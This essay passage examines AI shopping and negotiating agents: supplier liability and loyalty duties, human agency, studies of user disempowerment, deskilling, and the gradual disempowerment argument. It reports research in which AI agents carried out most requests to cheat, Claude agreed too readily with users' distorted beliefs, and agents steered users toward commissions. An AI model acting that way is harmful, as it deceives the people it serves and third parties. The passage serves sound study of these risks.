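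American Express can't improve the software, but it decides which agents qualify for protection. If it stopped covering agents with high error rates, suppliers would have a reason to improve them. Full cover could make shoppers careless about their instructions, and insurers usually deal with that by having the customer pay the first part of a loss.

### Should suppliers owe a duty of loyalty?

Under US agency law, a human agent must be loyal, stay within their authority, keep confidences, be candid and be diligent. Liu drew on these five duties to design a test of negotiating AI agents. Liu also cites several legal and policy works that argue developers should design AI agents as fiduciaries, the legal term for people who must put someone else's interests before their own. Since software can't owe a duty, the law would have to place such a duty on the supplier.

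Courts already have a strong remedy against disloyal human agents. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a firm advised the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel while taking a €10 million commission from the seller, without properly disclosing it. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the buyers, who didn't have to prove that they had paid too much.

A rule requiring the agent's supplier to hand the user any secret commission would work well against steering. A user whose agent chose a television for the sake of a commission would struggle to prove a loss if the set was decent. Under this rule, she would only need to prove the payment, and the supplier would gain nothing by steering her.

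Disclosing that a free agent earns commissions may not protect its user enough, although people often argue that it would, because she could then allow for the commissions or pay for another agent. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, suggests that people don't allow for such incentives enough. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't fully correct for the exaggeration.

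Another objection is that loyalty conflicts with the supplier's business. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a social media company that depends on advertising can't easily put its users first when its directors also have to answer to shareholders. The same could apply to Meta and Muse. A strict duty of loyalty might end agents that are free to use and funded by commissions, and people who can't afford a subscription would lose the most. A narrower rule could allow advertising next to an agent's results but ban payments that affect its choices.

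Suppliers may also have clients on both sides of a deal. A lawyer normally can't represent both the buyer and the seller in a contested deal, but Claude represented both throughout Anthropic's two markets. If a few companies supply most agents, this will happen all the time. Banning it would make many deals impossible. A more practical rule would require the supplier to keep each client's information separate and give neither side priority.

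It is also hard to decide how well a loyal agent has to perform. In Liu's test, models got the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of scenarios. Even a simple program written with inside knowledge of the test succeeded in only 92%. If suppliers had to pay compensation for every failure, few would let their agents negotiate. The law doesn't require perfection from people either. A human fiduciary must hand over a secret commission even if she acted honestly, but she is liable for a bad bargain only if she was careless.

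Suppliers could face the same division. They would always have to give up secret payments, but they would have to compensate users for bad deals only if they had failed to take reasonable care. An example would be releasing an agent that they knew often revealed its user's limit. Their duty of loyalty wouldn't require them to carry out dishonest instructions, just as a lawyer doesn't have to lie for a client.

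To expose secret commissions, the law could require suppliers to record every payment from sellers, show those records to a regulator, and prove that the payments did not affect what the agent chose.

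## What delegation does to human agency

If an agent buys the wrong television, a refund can make up for it. It is harder to say what a person loses, if anything, when agents make more and more of her decisions and most of the results are good. Human agency means people's capacity to set their own goals, make informed choices, and contest or reverse what others do in their name. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as a person's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment".

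Four questions make the idea easier to apply to a particular errand:

1. Does the agent pursue the person's own goals?
2. Does she know enough to make the choice, or to approve it?
3. Can she contest or reverse it?
4. Could she still do the job without the agent?

### Wanting something and wanting to want it

People have desires they would rather not act on, which complicates the question about goals. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of a drug addict who craves the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him to take it. On Frankfurt's account, the addict acts freely only when he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

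A grocery agent can work against its user's plans by ordering what she usually buys. If she has ordered crisps every week for a year, the agent will order more, even if she is now trying to give them up.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. On this view, people can give up choices without giving up autonomy. Odysseus did this when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A shopper does much the same when she tells her agent to refuse any request she makes for crisps after 10 p.m.

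Dworkin also required that nobody subvert a person's reflection on her desires through manipulation or deception, which is why the choice has to be informed. An assistant that spends months persuading someone to want a different career could make all her desires consistent without making the new career her own idea.

On one view, autonomy describes how a person lives over a long period, so delegating one grocery order to an agent hardly matters. But delegation can last for years, so it also matters whether people can reverse the agent's decisions and still do the tasks themselves.

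### Groceries, a salary and a cancer

The table applies the four questions to three errands.

| | Grocery reorder | Salary negotiation | Choice of medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own goals? | Mostly, though old orders may reflect habits she wants to drop | Pay is easy to state, but a good start with a new manager is not | Only the patient knows how much each side effect would bother him |
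| Informed? | She can read the list in a minute | She may not know what the agent revealed or turned down | He needs the odds and some idea of life after each treatment |
| Reversible? | Usually | She can refuse the offer but can't erase a bad impression | He can stop monitoring a tumour, but he can't undo surgery |
| Could she or he still do it? | Yes | She may never learn to ask for a raise | He always needed a doctor, but he can still weigh the options |

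The grocery order is a good candidate for full delegation. The salary negotiation is a less clear case. An agent might win a new graduate an extra $3,000, but she will have to discuss her pay in person later, and practice now would help. She could have the agent play the employer in a rehearsal and then negotiate for herself.

The choice of treatment for early prostate cancer depends most on the patient's own judgement. In *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 British men with the disease. Between 2% and 3% of each treatment group died of the cancer within 15 years. Surgery caused more incontinence and sexual problems, but the cancer spread in about twice as many of the monitored men as in those who had surgery or radiotherapy.

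An agent could read the trial, explain it and book the appointments. If it also chose the treatment, it would have to decide how bad incontinence is compared with living with an untreated tumour. That judgement would be easy to miss in a recommendation, just as similar judgements are easy to miss when an agent acts on a forecast.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for lost agency in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over a week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

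In one example, a woman wants to protect a forest from developers but has no time to write to the planners, so she asks an AI to draft her comment. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, her action no longer fits her values, although she understood the issue and was capable of writing the comment herself.

Since researchers can't see a person's values in a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for such harm, using Claude models to rate each conversation from "none" to "severe". They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude wrote.

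| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 |

Moderate or severe potential for harm was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and healthcare (about 5%) than in those about software (under 1%). In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude rarely invented facts and more often agreed too readily with what users already suspected, for instance that their relatives were spying on them.

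In the cases closest to delegation, some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and tell them when to send it, and they appeared to send the text unchanged. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". An agent with access to a user's messages could send the text itself, removing the user's last chance to notice that it didn't sound like her.

These rates are rough. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted a message later and never told Claude. The model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The real rate of harm is probably higher than the visible rate, by an unknown amount.

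In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users had adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their values, presumably because they knew they had done so. A company that trains its agents on user ratings may therefore reward some of the behaviour it should discourage. People with weaker agents in Project Deal also seemed not to notice their losses.

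The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Claude may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems.

Deference isn't always harmful under this definition. Someone who follows good advice with accurate beliefs and for her own reasons hasn't lost anything.

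### How often assistants hand a decision back

Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models for six behaviours that they think support human agency. They had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each behaviour, then sent the messages to the models and had OpenAI's o3 grade the replies.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |
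| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student find the answer instead of giving it | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |

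No company's models did well at everything. Anthropic's had the best overall results and scored 60% on leaving major decisions to the user, compared with 18% for xAI's. But they did worst at respecting unusual preferences, scoring 25%. A typical reply to someone facing a major decision opened with hesitation but still recommended an option.

Better models didn't reliably support agency more. Four of the newest scored between 62% and 81% on asking for missing information, while twelve older models scored below 10%. But on social boundaries, Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%, down from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

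The scoring also depends on debatable views about what people need. A patient who has read about three treatments may reasonably want a recommendation, and a busy shopper may prefer a good guess to another question. Human graders agreed with one another even less than o3 agreed with their average. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to try to maximise the scores.

### Asking an agent to cheat

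Delegation can also affect which goals people are willing to pursue. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

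| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| They made the reports themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

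To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, she can set the program to favour profit without specifying a false report. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness makes cheating feel less dishonest.

Most people, though, instruct agents in ordinary language, and the results there were milder. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. This was close to the rate for written rules, and people didn't clearly ask for more cheating from AI than from humans. The 15% honesty rate may apply better to apps that let users set an agent to "tough" or "profit first" with a slider.

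The human and AI agents differed much more in how they responded to requests to cheat. The researchers repeated the test with a tax task, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. AI agents carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Cheating could therefore increase even if people didn't ask for it more often.

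Köbis and colleagues then tried giving the model three different warnings: that dishonesty is unfair, that misreporting the result is dishonest, and that misreporting is strictly forbidden. They put each warning either in the developer's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message.

The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die task, it was the only warning that stopped most cheating by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, though the older GPT-4 responded to all the warnings. A company would find this hard to apply widely. Because a ban on misreporting dice rolls doesn't cover false insurance claims, the company would have to predict each kind of cheating and write a separate ban for it.

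The models are old, and people could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the dice. Other experiments had less worrying results. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were no less generous when someone had chosen to delegate to a language model than when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* links delegation to more cooperation in a game where a group has to share the burden of avoiding a loss.

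The same paper describes an older experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money tended to pick the agents who would give the least away. People used agents to act unethically for them long before AI, but some of those human agents refused.

### More work than anyone can check

A person can contest a decision only if she knows about it, and Anthropic's agents already produce more than its staff can easily read.

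Wilmers and colleagues found six agent hours there for each employee hour, but this ratio doesn't show that agents do six times as much work. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the researchers added up the running time of every agent and sub-agent, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that people work 40 hours a week. Ten agents running side by side for an hour therefore count as ten hours, even if a person could have done the same work in one.

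But reading agents' work still takes time. Suppose an hour of an agent's work takes five minutes to read. Reading then takes up half the working day with six agent hours for every human hour, and all of it with twelve. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

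Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that staff got more done, with lawyers processing more contracts and salespeople closing more deals. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes an earlier staff survey in which most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They supervised the rest, so their attention limited how much they could safely hand over.

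People who read an agent's work can still miss its mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* People with a computerised aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag. People without it missed 3% of the same events, because they were watching the instruments themselves.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

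A better agent could therefore make its user worse at catching errors, even though fewer errors may get through overall. If people checked purchases as they checked those images, they would miss 3.5 errors in 100 purchases by an agent that got 50 wrong, and 0.3 by an agent that got one wrong. The improvement is worth having unless the rare remaining errors are much more expensive.

Airports keep luggage screeners alert by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags. An agent's software could test users in a similar way by occasionally proposing a purchase that breaks their rules. If they approved it, the software would cancel it and tell them. Users might find this annoying, but it would show whether they check purchases before approving them.

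Asking people for fewer approvals would probably help more. A family whose agent makes 200 small decisions a month can't study them all, but perhaps only five are hard to undo. The family could check those five carefully and read a random sample of the rest. If it reads one in ten, it has a 10% chance of seeing a mistake the agent makes once, but a 65% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake the agent makes ten times.

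### Skills that people stop practising

People can lose a skill without losing agency. Sharma and colleagues point out that sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars now have satellite navigation. The loss matters when someone needs the skill to understand their situation, act on their values or tell whether the agent is wrong.

Doctors may already have experienced this kind of loss. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so different patients or heavier workloads might explain part of the drop.

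*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how AI help affects learning a skill in the first place. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students received different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the drop in exam results.

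Design therefore makes a large difference, at least for students. An agent that negotiates a salary could explain each counter-offer it makes. But most adults who delegate an errand want it finished and would probably skip the explanations.

Engineers at Anthropic worry about losing the skills they need to supervise agents, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These are employees' statements to their employer and don't measure their skills.

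Fewer beginners may also get the chance to learn. NDTV reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and that about a third of its machine-learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. The company was still hiring more technical staff overall, and the figures don't prove that AI caused the shift. But if other companies did the same, in ten years they could run short of experienced people to check the agents.

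### The argument for gradual disempowerment

So far, these losses have affected one person or one company at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many sensible handovers could together cost humanity its influence over society, even if no AI system ever rebels. Two members of the team also worked on the study of Claude conversations. Their argument has four main steps:

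1. People and firms hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply.
2. Competition penalises those who hold back.
3. The economy and the state serve people partly because they need people's work. As they need people less, they serve them less.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to stop, until people can't recover their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues call the result an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly end in human extinction. Their argument is about AI that can replace people in almost all kinds of work. Today's agents are very far from that, completing well under 1% of purchases, so nobody can yet test the argument directly.

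### Lawyers, brokers and people without either

The best objection to worrying about delegating any single task is that people have always relied on others. Someone who sells her house through a broker doesn't usually feel that she has lost control of her life. She sets the goal, can reject any offer, and has more free time.

Cheap agents could extend that advantage to people who never had it, such as a nurse on night shifts who can't spend the afternoon on hold with her phone company. She loses no skill by using an agent, because she had no chance to negotiate before. Anthropic staff said 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise.

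In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning. But optimists may be more inclined to delegate, and Anthropic, which ran the survey, sells AI.

The comparison with brokers has limits. A broker owes her client legal duties, while the company supplying a digital agent may profit from steering its users. Brokers also work separately, so a greedy broker harms a few dozen clients. But one update to a popular model could change millions of decisions overnight.

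Kulveit and colleagues would add that brokers are people who earn wages, spend them and vote, so a society that runs on brokers still depends on human beings. The objection is convincing for the nurse and her phone bill, but it doesn't answer the argument about society as a whole.

### When caution loses money

According to Kulveit and colleagues, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to rivals that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. Sharma and colleagues expect the pressure to delegate to start earlier, when people who work without AI have to compete with people who rely on it.

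But careful firms can also outcompete careless ones. Suppose an insurer pays staff $10 to check each claim decision its agent makes, and each check prevents mistakes that would cost $15 on average. If the insurer bears the cost of mistakes, checking saves it $5 a claim, and a rival that skips the checks will do worse.

If $12 of the $15 falls on customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, the insurer spends $10 to save only $3, so the careless rival can charge less. Competition therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage mainly when someone else pays for the mistakes. Governments can change that by making insurers compensate those customers.

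Customers won't always reward the more honest firm either. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose agents based on how they had reported past die rolls, people preferred the dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

Rules that apply to every firm take away the advantage of cutting corners. Countries banned child labour even though each factory could have saved money by using it. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers pay taxes and meet safety rules when they use human workers, but face few equivalent obligations when they use AI. A government could narrow that gap, though it might hesitate if it feared losing business to another country.

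### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want if AI did most of the work. Companies supply coffee, for example, because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments also rely on people's taxes.

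One objection is that institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again and educate severely disabled children who may never hold a job. Law, voting and ordinary decency help explain this.

However, those people live among workers. Pensioners have working children, and most voters expect to grow old. Nobody has seen how well pensions hold up in a country where hardly anyone works.

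Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

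Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward. If the comparison with AI holds, much depends on who controls the new wealth and how strong a country's institutions are when it arrives. People who received a secure share of AI profits could keep buying coffee, and companies would keep competing to sell it to them.

Kulveit and colleagues think something like this is possible. In their milder scenario, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much people value control as well as comfort. By the four tests, they would have lost something even if they could buy everything they wanted.

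### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the most direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that they describe a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, and he sees none in which people notice the trend, organise and slow it down. People react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

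The historian Alex Roland compared a new technology to an open door. People decide whether to build the door, and then whether to go through it.

This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to make organised resistance harder.

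Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is only one possibility. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity".

The timing of any resistance probably matters a great deal. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it would achieve little once AI could do their jobs. Voters can still change the law after that, but they will find it harder to take work back from AI if nobody remembers how to do it.
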